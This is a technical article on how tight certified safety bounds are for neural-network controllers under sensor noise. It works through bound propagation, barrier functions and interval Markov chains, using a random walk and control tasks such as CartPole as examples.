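# How tight certified safety bounds are for neural-network controllers, and what tightness costs

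## What a certified safety bound is and why it falls below the truth

A neural-network controller is a neural network that receives measurements of a machine's state many times a second and outputs the next action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers use these networks in cars, robots and power systems because they can control machines with complicated, nonlinear behaviour. Good test results don't guarantee safety, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing demand for formal proofs that such controllers are safe.

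A certified safety bound is a number, together with a proof that the true probability of staying safe is at least that high. The number is often well below the true probability, and a controller that never fails in simulation can get a weak bound or none. Most of this shortfall, or slack, comes from approximations in the proof, and removing it usually takes more computation.

CartPole, a standard test problem, shows what the proof has to cover. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle changes. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, trained a network with three layers of 200 neurons for this task, then added a random error between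 $-r$ and $r$ to each of the four sensor readings at every step. The number $r$ is the perturbation radius, the largest error that the noise (or an attacker) may add to a reading.

At each step, the true state is $s_t$, the sensors report $s_t + \delta_t$, the network $\pi$ outputs the action $a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t)$, and the physics $f$ produces the next state $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The physics acts on the true state, so a misreading $\delta_t$ does harm only through the push it causes. But that push changes the next state, which changes the next reading, and so on. Engineers call the cart and pole the plant, and the plant and controller together the closed loop. Much research on verifying neural networks is open-loop, meaning that it checks a network's outputs for given inputs and leaves out the plant, but a safety claim about the pole has to cover the whole loop.

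Let $S_u$ be the set of unsafe states, here the ones where the pole has tipped too far. The safety probability from a starting state $s_0$ is

$$p_T(s_0) = \Pr[\, s_t \notin S_u \text{ for every } t \le T \,],$$

where $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the claim holds. A certified lower bound is a number $\ell$ with a proof that $p_T(s_0) \ge \ell$ for every permitted starting state. The horizon matters a lot. If the pole had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, it would survive 500 steps about 95 per cent of the time and 50,000 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. Over an infinite horizon its safety probability would be zero.

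### Worst-case and probabilistic claims

A worst-case claim covers every perturbation within the radius. For the pole, this means that no sequence of sensor errors of size $r$ or less can make it fall, even if an attacker picks the errors one by one. Zhi and colleagues call their worst-case claim "almost-sure safety", and the condition they check covers every state and every permitted error. A probabilistic claim is weaker because it assumes that the errors follow a known distribution and gives only a lower bound on the chance that the pole stays up.

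A worst-case proof implies a safety probability of 1 for any noise within the radius, but the reverse is not true. If one particular sequence of misreadings topples the pole, and random noise produces it once in a billion runs, then the worst-case claim is false and no verifier can prove it, yet the safety probability is 0.999999999. This is why Zhi and colleagues try for the worst-case proof first and use probability bounds when that fails.

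Tightness is how close a certificate comes to the truth, and its measure differs between the two kinds of claim. For worst-case claims, it is the share of states that the verifier can certify. If the pole is truly safe from 980 out of 1,000 small starting regions and the verifier proves this for 900, then 80 safe regions go without a certificate. For probabilistic claims, it is the gap between the true probability and the bound. If the true probability of staying safe is 0.99 and the bound is 0.90, the gap is 0.09, and the bound allows a failure rate of up to 0.10, ten times the true rate of 0.01.

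Tightness is separate from soundness, which requires only that the proof be valid. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a set used as an approximation for certification may include values that no real input produces, but it must not omit any value that a real input does produce. A bound can therefore be sound but useless to an engineer, such as "the safety probability is at least 0", which is true of any controller.

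A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a controller is unsafe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make this point in *Closing the Loop* about their own verifier, which checks an enclosure of the system's possible states and returns either "verified" or "inconclusive". In the pole example, Zhi and colleagues saw no failures in simulation at a perturbation radius of 0.01, but they could not find a certificate of the ordinary type. A relaxed type, with conditions that span two steps instead of one, then proved the same loop safe.

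### What simulation can and cannot establish

Estimating the true safety probability by simulation takes little computation. If the pole is simulated 10,000 times from one starting state, the fraction of runs in which it stays up will usually be close to the true value for that state. But simulation can miss rare failures. If the pole falls in 1 run out of 10,000 on average, 10,000 runs will contain no falls about 37 per cent of the time. More runs reduce this risk, but there are infinitely many starting states and simulation can test only some of them. Random noise is also unlikely to produce the exact sequence of errors that an attacker would choose.

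For these reasons, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) counts testing among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors. Testing can reveal errors, and verifiers use it for that. CORA, a tool in the annual competition described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), usually simulates random runs first and attempts a safety proof only if none of them breaks the specification.

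A middle option is to draw enough random samples to support a formal statement at a chosen confidence level. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables, but a small set of states may still violate the certificate's conditions.

### Slack in a network with two neurons

A proof about every state has to handle infinitely many inputs at once, and approximation starts there. The effect is already visible in a network with one input and two neurons. Both are ReLUs, a common type of neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network is

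$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

At most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so $N(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the largest output is 1. Suppose any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The network is then safe, and the question is whether a verifier can prove it.

Most scalable verifiers use bound propagation, which pushes a description of all possible inputs through the network layer by layer. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the description is a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. When $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound is twice the true maximum, and the proof fails. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 in one neuron and $-1$ in the other, but the intervals don't record that both neurons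 share an input. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of the same problem in plain arithmetic. When $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval subtraction places $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is always 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps the link to the input. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. The interesting neurons are the unstable ones, whose input $v$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, so that the neuron may be on or off. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the standard upper line as

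$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the two neurons get the upper bounds $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. When the verifier adds these, $x$ cancels and the sum is exactly 1, so the proof succeeds.

The extra precision takes more computation, since the verifier has to carry a coefficient for every input through every layer. It also has to choose a slope from 0 to 1 for each lower line, which passes through the origin, and a poor choice loosens the bound again. Equal slopes for the two neurons give the correct minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give $-1$. Modern verifiers search for good slopes by numerical optimisation, which adds to the running time.

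Splitting the input range at zero and using plain intervals on each half also removes the slack. The second neuron is always off for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the first is always off for $x$ between $-1$ and 0, so the output is at most 1 on each half. This takes two passes of the crude method and gives the same bound as the better one.

Building the network differently cannot always make interval bounds exact. Baader and colleagues report an earlier result that no ReLU network computing the absolute value has an exact interval analysis on every input range. Linear bounds, however, are exact on at least one network for any convex, piecewise-linear function of one variable, such as the absolute value.

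Even this fails with two inputs, as the maximum of two numbers shows. A network can compute it as $\max(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. With $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU gives a bound of $(x+y+1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for this function has such slack on some input box if the verifier approximates each neuron separately.

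The perturbation radius also affects tightness, as the two-neuron network shows. With an input of 0.4 and a radius of 0.2, $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, neither neuron can change state, and intervals give the exact answer. If the radius is 0.6, $x$ lies between $-0.2$ and 1, both neurons are unstable, and the interval bound is 1.2 against a true maximum of 1. In large networks, a larger radius makes many neurons unstable at once. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rapidly growing number of unstable neurons as one reason verifiers lose effectiveness at larger radii.

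### What it costs to remove slack

Scalability is how the computation needed for certification grows with the number of state variables, the size of the network and the horizon. Splitting added almost no computation in the example because there was one input and one obvious place to cut. In general, dividing each of $d$ variables into $k$ pieces produces $k^d$ boxes, since every piece of one variable combines with every piece of the others. With 100 pieces per variable, the pole's four state variables give 100 million boxes. An aircraft model with twelve state variables gives $10^{24}$ boxes, which would take about 30 billion years to check at a million per second.

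Verifiers avoid some of this by splitting a box only when its bound is inconclusive. This search is called branch and bound, and the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues runs it on tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The search can also split on neurons instead of inputs, treating "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" as separate cases. For $\max(x,y)$, one such split gives the exact answer, because the output is $x$ in one case and $y$ in the other. Splitting on neurons scales better than splitting on inputs for networks with many inputs, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). But each unstable neuron can still double the number of cases. If all 600 neurons in the pole's controller were unstable, there would be $2^{600}$ combinations, a number with 181 digits.

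There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a clever algorithm will remove this obstacle. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given set leads to an output in a given set, where linear inequalities describe both sets. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all. Katz and colleagues proposed the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

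The difficulty comes from the number of possible on/off patterns of the neurons. Once a pattern is fixed, what remains is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem becomes tractable. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. Exact methods also continue to improve. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) halve the number of yes/no variables needed for the last layer and report running times up to 75 per cent shorter than those of a competing exact verifier. They also prove that the same kind of saving is impossible in earlier layers unless P = NP.

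Most verifiers therefore accept some slack and try to reduce it as far as computing resources allow. According to Chiu and colleagues, linear bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons, whereas semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that gives tighter bounds, requires too much computation above about 10,000. Bounds that treat several neurons jointly are tighter than bounds on single neurons, but *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that they add significantly to running time and so applies them only to a small selection of neurons.

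Akinwande and colleagues measured the trade-off in a closed loop, using a simple vehicle model with four state variables. Their fast approximation of the vehicle's motion took 12 seconds. A more detailed approximation took 88 seconds and shrank the enclosure of the possible states at step 15 by a factor of 3.3.

### Where slack can enter

The network is only one source of slack in a full closed-loop proof. In Chiu and colleagues' account, the verifier loses precision in the network when it encloses a layer's possible values in too large a set, and again when it draws loose linear bounds over that set. The plant adds slack over time because the enclosure from one step is the input to the next. If the true set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses each turned box in a new upright one, the box is 16 times too wide after eight steps. A grid adds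 slack because the verifier checks a condition only at selected states and must demand a margin at each one to cover the states in between. The margin that Zhi and colleagues use grows with the grid spacing and with how sharply the network, the plant and the certificate can change between neighbouring states. Probability inequalities also add slack. Many proofs use a barrier function, a score that is low in starting states and high in unsafe ones. If the score is never negative, starts at 0.1 and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.1. The same limit applies to a score that sinks steadily to zero and has no chance of reaching 1. Finally, a bound usually has to hold for every initial state. If the pole is safe with probability 0.99 when it starts upright and 0.80 when it starts at the edge of the permitted tilt, no single valid bound can exceed 0.80, however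 exact the rest of the proof is.

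## A random walk whose true safety probability is known

For most controlled systems nobody knows the true safety probability, so it is hard to say how much of a weak bound is slack. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, use an example simple enough to have a known answer. A point moves along a line. Its position after $k$ steps is $x_k$, and each step adds a random amount $v_k$:

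$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k.$$

The random step $v_k$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The point starts between $-0.25$ and 0.25 and must stay between $-1$ and 1 for 10 steps. There is no controller or neural network, so any gap between a bound and the true safety probability comes from the certificate.

The true safety probability is 0.9884, the value for a walk that starts at 0.25 or $-0.25$, because a bound has to hold for the worst permitted start. A walk that starts at 0 stays inside about 99.8 per cent of the time.

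### Working backwards from the last step

The exact probability comes from dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by starting at the last one. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that a walk at position $x$ after $k$ steps is already outside or will leave by step 10. At the end there is nothing left to happen, so $V_{10}(x)$ is 1 outside the interval and 0 inside it. For every earlier step,

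$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is outside } [-1,1],\\ \mathbb{E}[\,V_{k+1}(x+v)\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is inside.}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random move $v$. The safety probability from $x_0$ is $1 - V_0(x_0)$.

With one step left, a walk at 1 has a 50 per cent chance of leaving. At 0.9 the chance is 16 per cent, at 0.8 it is 2.3 per cent, and at 0.25 it is about 3 in 100 trillion. $V_9$ is therefore almost zero over most of the interval and rises steeply near the ends. Each further step back averages over the possible next positions, which spreads some of this risk inwards. After ten steps back, the chance of leaving from 0.25 is 1.16 per cent.

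The same recursion works for a closed loop with a neural-network controller, with $x+v$ replaced by the state that follows when the network acts at $x$. If engineers are still choosing the controller, they pick the action with the smallest failure probability at each state. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that no controller does better than one of this kind, which uses only the current state and the step number and never randomises.

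The recursion needs $V_k$ at infinitely many points. In one dimension, numerical integration can approximate it very closely. With several state variables and nonlinear dynamics, this is impractical, so verifiers replace $V_k$ with a larger function that is easier to compute. This overestimates the failure probability, so the safety bound remains valid. Barrier functions and finite abstractions were developed as separate methods, but Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both replace $V_k$ in this way in the same recursion.

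### The barrier bound

A stochastic barrier function $B$ replaces all ten functions with a single one. It has to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state. Two numbers then determine the bound. The first, $\eta$, is the highest value of $B$ on the starting states. The other, $\beta$, is the largest amount by which $B$ can be expected to rise in one step from anywhere in the safe set $X_s$:

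$$\beta = \max\Big(0,\ \sup_{x \in X_s} \big(\mathbb{E}[B(x+v)] - B(x)\big)\Big).$$

For a horizon of $H$ steps, the safety probability is at least

$$1 - (\eta + \beta H).$$

The proof runs backwards, like the recursion. The claim is that $V_k(x) \le B(x) + (H-k)\beta$ at every state and every step. At the last step this holds because $V_H$ is 0 or 1 and $B$ is at least as large in both cases. Now suppose that it holds at step $k+1$. If $x$ is unsafe, then $V_k(x) = 1 \le B(x)$. If $x$ is safe, then

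$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x+v)] \le \mathbb{E}[B(x+v)] + (H-k-1)\beta \le B(x) + (H-k)\beta.$$

At step 0 the right-hand side is at most $\eta + \beta H$ for every permitted start. Older proofs, which go back to Harold Kushner's 1967 book on stochastic stability, use supermartingales instead. When $\beta$ is 0, the value of $B$ along the walk is a supermartingale until the walk leaves the safe set, and the bound is the same for every horizon.

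Most of the slack enters at the last inequality in the proof. At every step, it replaces the expected rise in $B$ at the walk's actual position with the worst expected rise anywhere in the safe set. A walk that starts at 0.25 may never come near the place where $B$ rises fastest, but the bound still adds $\beta$ ten times.

The $B$ that best matches $V_H$ is $V_H$ itself, the indicator function, which is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, but it gives a useless bound. Its $\eta$ is 0, but its $\beta$ is 0.5 because a walk right at the edge has a one-half chance of stepping outside. The failure bound therefore grows by 0.5 per step, reaching 1 at a horizon of two steps and 5 at ten. At both horizons, the bound guarantees only that the safety probability is at least 0.

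A smoother function does much better. Take $B(x) = x^2$, which is never negative and is above 1 outside the interval. Since $v$ has mean 0 and variance 0.01,

$$\mathbb{E}[(x+v)^2] - x^2 = 0.01$$

at every position. The parabola rises by the same small amount everywhere, so no single bad spot inflates $\beta$. Its highest value on the starting states is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and the bound is $1 - (0.0625 + 0.1) = 0.8375$. The price of the gentle slope is that $B$ is no longer 0 on the starting states.

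### Cells instead of a function

A finite abstraction divides the interval into cells and treats everything outside as one more cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian use an interval Markov chain, which records the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. With 20 cells, each is 0.1 wide. In the last cell, the probability of leaving in the next step ranges from 0.16 at position 0.9 to 0.50 at position 1, and the chain records these two values. With 100 cells, the last one runs from 0.98 to 1, and the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.50.

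The verifier then runs the backward recursion on the cells. For each cell and each step, it finds the worst distribution over next cells that fits within the stored intervals and adds up to 1. This is a linear program that can be solved by sorting. The verifier gives every next cell its lowest permitted probability, then distributes the remainder, starting with the cells with the highest failure probability.

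The bound is loose for two reasons. First, each cell has one value for all its points, so the recursion can treat the walk as if it were at the worst end of its cell before every step. With 20 cells, this can move the walk 0.1 closer to the edge each time, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. Second, the probability intervals are independent of each other, so the linear program can use two maximum probabilities at once even if one occurs at the left end of the cell and the other at the right end. The two-neuron network lost precision in the same way.

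Both sources shrink with the cells. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true probability if the transition probabilities have a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that they change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the starting state. In their proof, cells of width $\delta$ add an error of at most $L\delta$ per step, and so at most $HL\delta$ in total. For a safe set of width $l$ in $n$ dimensions, an error below $\varepsilon$ then needs about

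$$\left(\frac{lHL}{\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

cells. For the random walk, $L$ is about 4, and an error of 0.01 would need 8,000 cells. In practice far fewer are enough, and Laurenti and Lahijanian themselves call the rate conservative.

They recommend measuring the error more directly by also computing an upper bound on the safety probability. The same recursion gives this bound if the verifier looks for the best permitted distribution at each step instead of the worst. The true probability lies between the two bounds, whereas a barrier gives only a lower bound. On systems with no known answer, the gap between the bounds shows how much a finer grid could still improve them.

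### What each method certified

Laurenti and Lahijanian applied both methods to the walk. They searched for polynomial barriers using sum-of-squares optimisation, which considers only polynomials that are sums of squares of other polynomials. Such polynomials cannot be negative, and the restriction makes the search a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. The last column divides the failure rate that each bound permits by the true rate of 0.0116.

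| Certificate | Certified safety probability | Permitted failure rate relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator function | 0 | 86 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.001 | 86 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 | 15 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 0.8379 | 14 |
| Polynomial barrier, degrees 12 and 16 | 0.8386 | 14 |
| Neural barrier, two layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 | 17 |
| Interval Markov chain, 20 cells | 0.751 | 21 |
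| Interval Markov chain, 100 cells | 0.975 | 2.2 |
| True value | 0.9884 | 1 |

For 20 cells, the caption of their plot gives 0.756 instead of 0.751, a difference too small to matter.

The 0.001 for degree 2 must come from the way the optimiser searched, because the parabola $x^2$ certifies 0.8375. Degree 2 is the lowest degree that can work. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) proves that no linear function gives a useful bound, because a sloping line is negative somewhere and a constant must be at least 1.

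The polynomials hardly improve past degree 4, and a different shape would add only a little. For example, a barrier that is 0 between $-0.12$ and 0.12 and grows quadratically outside that range certifies 0.849. No barrier can get close to 0.9884, because the same $B$, $\eta$ and $\beta$ give a valid bound for every horizon $H$. The straight line $\eta + \beta H$ must therefore lie above the true failure probability at all horizons, and that probability is almost flat at first and rises more steeply later. A walk from 0.25 leaves the interval within 60 steps about 39 per cent of the time, so $\eta + 60\beta$ is at least 0.39. Since $\eta$ is not negative, $\eta + 10\beta$ is at least a sixth of that, or 0.065. No barrier of any shape can therefore certify more than about 0.94 for 10 steps with this bound.

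The straight-line bound also becomes useless at long horizons. With $x^2$, the certified probability reaches 0 after 94 steps, while the true probability starting from 0.25 is still about 42 per cent. Some later certificates use bounds that decay exponentially with time, or conditions that span several steps, to reduce this gap.

The abstraction has no such limit, but it needs enough cells. With 20 cells, its error was 0.24, worse than the parabola's. With 100 cells, the error fell to 0.013.

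This takes little computation in one dimension, where the 100-cell chain needs about 1,000 small linear programs for 10 steps. In four dimensions, 100 cells per axis make 100 million cells, as they did for the pole. Ten steps would then take a billion linear programs, and a full table of transition intervals would have $10^{16}$ entries. Many of those entries are practically zero and can be left out, and factored abstractions save more storage by keeping the probabilities for each variable separately, but neither reduces the number of cells. Going from 20 to 100 cells per axis multiplies the cell count by 5 in one dimension and by 625 in four.

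For linear or polynomial systems, solving a single optimisation problem is often enough to find a polynomial barrier, without a grid. That problem grows with the number of variables, since a polynomial of degree 8 has 9 coefficients in one variable and 3,003 in six.

### Whether the shape matters on nonlinear systems

On the random walk, a neural barrier did slightly worse than a parabola. The safe set is an interval with the starting states in the middle, which suits a parabola. Other systems have irregularly shaped unsafe regions close to the starting states, and it is hard for a polynomial to be high on those regions and low on the starting states.

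Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, tested this on three systems over 10 steps. Their barrier was a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They trained it to keep $\eta + \beta H$ small and penalized violations of the barrier conditions. Training on samples does not guarantee that the conditions hold at the states in between, so they then checked the whole state space with linear bound propagation and branch and bound.

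On a linear model of an animal population, the neural barrier and the best polynomial barrier both certified a safety probability above 0.999. The polynomial took minutes and the network took a few hours. The second system had polynomial dynamics, with two separate starting regions and two unsafe regions. Polynomial barriers certified 0.23 at degree 8 and 0.68 at degree 13, and the search failed at degree 15. The neural barrier certified 0.992. Mathiesen and colleagues plotted both kinds of barrier and found that the polynomial stayed below 1 over a much smaller region than the neural barrier did. A barrier can certify safety only where it is below 1.

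The third system was a simple car with constant speed and turning rate, and random noise in its heading. The neural barrier certified 87 per cent. According to the paper's text, the polynomial method either gave 0 or ran out of memory, but the results table lists only failures. The car's motion depends on sines and cosines, so the polynomial method had to use linear approximations on a grid.

This was clear progress in 2022, because there had been no useful bound for the car before. But 87 per cent is a loose bound. The published settings imply that the true probability of staying inside the safe region is 1, which is 13 percentage points higher. The car starts at $(-0.95, 0)$, moves 0.1 per step, and has to stay inside a square that extends 1.9 in each direction from the origin. The nearest side is 0.95 away. The first step runs parallel to that side, and the other nine cover at most 0.9,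 so the car cannot leave the square in 10 steps, however much noise affects its heading.

So the shape of the barrier matters a great deal when the alternative can't fit the problem. A better shape doesn't remove the loss from adding a worst-case $\beta$ at every step, and a neural barrier adds some slack because the verifier has to bound the network. Training also involves a trade-off between the two parts of the bound, $\beta$ and $\eta$. When Mathiesen and colleagues trained on larger boxes around each sample, they got flatter barriers, with a smaller $\beta$ and a larger $\eta$.

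### Piecewise barriers

Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, combine the barrier with the grid. Their barrier has one constant value $b_i$ on each cell $i$ and the value 1 on the unsafe set. The expected value of the barrier after a step is then a weighted sum, and the condition for cell $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j b_j\, p_{ij} + p_{iu} \le b_i + \beta.$$

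Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and $p_{iu}$ is the probability of moving to the unsafe set. The condition must hold for all probabilities within the intervals computed for cell $i$. This method doesn't require verifying a neural network or fitting a polynomial. Mazouz and colleagues prove that, as the cells shrink, the best barrier of this kind certifies at least as high a safety probability as any continuous barrier.

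Three methods can solve for the values $b_i$. The first is a single large linear program. It gives the exact optimum, but its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of cells. The second is also exact. It alternates between two smaller programs, one that computes a barrier and one that looks for permitted probabilities that violate it, until no violation is found. The third is gradient descent, which uses the least memory but can stop before it reaches the optimum. On one problem with 5,890 cells, all three certified a safety probability of 0.929. The linear program took 8,192 seconds, the alternating method 458 and gradient descent 134.

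That problem shows why polynomial barriers give loose bounds. A point in the plane moves halfway towards the origin at each step, with some noise, and has to avoid two small square obstacles near its starting region. A polynomial of degree 30 certified a safety probability of only 0.075 after 197 seconds, because it had to be at least 1 on the obstacles and was still as high as 0.87 on the starting states. A neural barrier certified 0.93 in an hour, and a piecewise barrier with 2,926 cells did the same in 69 seconds.

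Adding cells tightened the bound a lot at first, then very little. With 900 cells the piecewise barrier certified 0.494, well below the 0.792 of a neural barrier, and with 1,444 it certified 0.921. Going from 2,926 cells to 24,336 raised the bound only from 0.927 to 0.938 and increased the total time from 69 seconds to more than an hour.

In higher dimensions, the coarseness of the grid limits how tight the bound can be. For a quadrotor model with six state variables and no obstacles, a piecewise barrier with 15,625 cells certified a safety probability of at least 0.901 in just under an hour, and a polynomial barrier of degree 8 certified 0.900 in about two hours and 24 minutes. With two obstacles added, the polynomial certified 0, and a piecewise barrier with 46,656 cells certified 0.900 in just under three hours. For a model with eight state variables, the best bound was 0.560 after about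 eleven and a half hours, compared with a safety probability of about 0.95 in simulation. The grid had 128,000 cells, which is fewer than five per axis on average, while the random walk needed 100 on its single axis to get within 0.013 of the true probability.

Mazouz and colleagues compare their barriers with polynomial and neural ones but not with an interval Markov chain, which needs the same table of transition intervals. On the same grid, the chain's bound is never worse than the piecewise barrier's, because the proof of the barrier bound, applied cell by cell, shows that the chain's recursion gives a failure probability of at most $b_i + \beta H$. The piecewise barrier has the advantage that a single function covers every horizon, including an infinite one if $\beta$ is 0.

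A single function is also convenient for designing a controller. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use one linear program to find the barrier and the controller actions that together give the best bound. The controller applies one fixed action in each cell, so it is much simpler than a neural network. For a wheeled robot with four state variables, they certified a safety probability of at least 0.82 over 50 steps using 1,800 cells. Using 2,400 cells raised this to 0.95 and increased the computing time from 2,790 to 3,946 seconds. None of 500 simulated runs failed, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.6 per cent, while the bound allows 5 per cent.

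Smaller systems were much faster. For an unstable linear system with two state variables, increasing the number of cells from 81 to 100 raised the bound from 0.70 to 0.98, in 2.4 seconds, and using 400 cells did not visibly improve it. For a model of three heated rooms, 900 cells gave a bound of 0.95 in 497 seconds. Without the controller, the certified probability for the rooms was 0, so most of the gain there came from changing the system rather than from a tighter proof.

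### Barriers built from the recursion

If the main loss comes from adding the same $\beta$ everywhere, a natural remedy is to let the permitted rise depend on where the system is. Some barrier conditions do this with an extra number $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x')] \le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha} + \beta,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. With $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the barrier may rise faster where it is already high, near the unsafe set, and has to rise more slowly in the middle. For a horizon of $T$ steps, the failure probability is then at most

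$$B(x_0)\,\alpha^{-T} + \beta \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \alpha^{-i},$$

and $\alpha = 1$ gives back the straight line.

Earlier versions of this bound required $\alpha\beta - \alpha + 1 \ge 0$. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, derive the bound from the backward recursion and find that this condition is stricter than necessary. The condition only serves to keep the bound at or above 1 on unsafe states, where the recursion equals 1. At any given unsafe state, the bound either only rises or only falls as the recursion moves back in time, so checking the first and last steps is enough without the condition.

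The new conditions improved the best bound only slightly. In the first example, the state starts at $-0.9$, is multiplied at each step by a random number between $-1.5$ and 0.5, and has to stay between $-1$ and 1 for 50 steps. The true failure probability is 0.2321. The best earlier bound was 0.5903, and the new one is 0.5891. However, the new conditions are less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$, which the user has to fix in advance. At $\alpha = 1.01$, they gave a bound of 0.5915, while the older conditions gave 0.7428.

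Their second example is the random walk again, now with 20 steps and a start between $-0.1$ and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the search over polynomials of degree 4 gave a failure bound of 0.21. The function $x^2$ gives the same bound, with 0.01 from the start and 0.01 from each of the 20 steps. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.96 reduced the bound to 0.19, but the older conditions gave the same value. Chen and colleagues say there was no improvement because the existing bounds were already quite tight. However, a direct calculation puts the true failure probability at about 0.04, so the bound of 0.19 is more than four times the true value. Chen and colleagues report no running times.

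## Four control tasks with noisy sensors

The random walk and the examples that followed it had no neural-network controller. With one, nobody can compute the true safety probability exactly, and the verifier has to bound the network as well as the plant. Zhi and colleagues built UniQQ for this case in 2024. Earlier barrier methods for neural-network controllers gave only worst-case proofs and left out sensor noise. Finite abstractions could handle probabilities, but one of them took up to 50 minutes to cover seven steps.

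UniQQ was tested on four tasks. In CartPole, the controller balances a pole on a cart. In Pendulum, it swings a rod up around a fixed end and keeps it upright. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, and the controller has to bring both the cart and the arm to rest. B1 is a nonlinear system with two state variables, which the controller has to keep out of dangerous regions. Each task has its own controller, ranging from two layers of 100 neurons for B1 to three layers of 200 for CartPole. The sensor errors are independent and uniform between $-r$ and $r$.

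The certificate $B$ is also a neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. UniQQ trains it on a grid of states, then checks the certificate's conditions. If some states violate them, it adds those states to the training data, refines the grid and starts again. This took three rounds on average. The certificates for infinite horizons took an average of 846 seconds to train and 498 seconds to check.

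Zhi and colleagues found that tightness "depends on specific systems and perturbations" and left the reasons to future work. Their formulas partly explain this dependence and show that some of the published bounds need correcting.

### Worst-case proofs as the noise grows

UniQQ first tries to prove that no permitted sequence of sensor errors can cause a failure. For this, $B$ has to be at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. For some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it also has to satisfy

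$$B(s') \le (1-\lambda)\,B(s)$$

for every state $s$ and every next state $s'$ that a permitted error can produce. A run that starts at or below zero then stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

If this fails, UniQQ can try a two-step certificate, a type of k-inductive certificate. It requires $B$ to be at most 0 in the first two states of every run, and whenever $B$ is at most 0 in two consecutive states, it must also be at most 0 in the next. This is easier to satisfy than the one-step rule, which applies to every state where $B$ is at most 0, including states that no run from a permitted start can reach. The two-step rule allows $B$ to become positive right after such a state, as long as no other state where $B$ is at most 0 leads to that state.

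| Task | Radius $r$ | One-step certificate | Two-step certificate | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | found | | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.01 | not found | found | 0 |
| CartPole | 0.03 | not found | | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | found | | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | not found | | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | not found | | 720 |
| Tora | 0 | found | | 0 |
| Tora | 0.02 | not found | found | 0 |
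| Tora | 0.04 | not found | | 1,113 |
| B1 | 0 | found | | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | found | | 0 |
| B1 | 0.2 | not found | | 43 |

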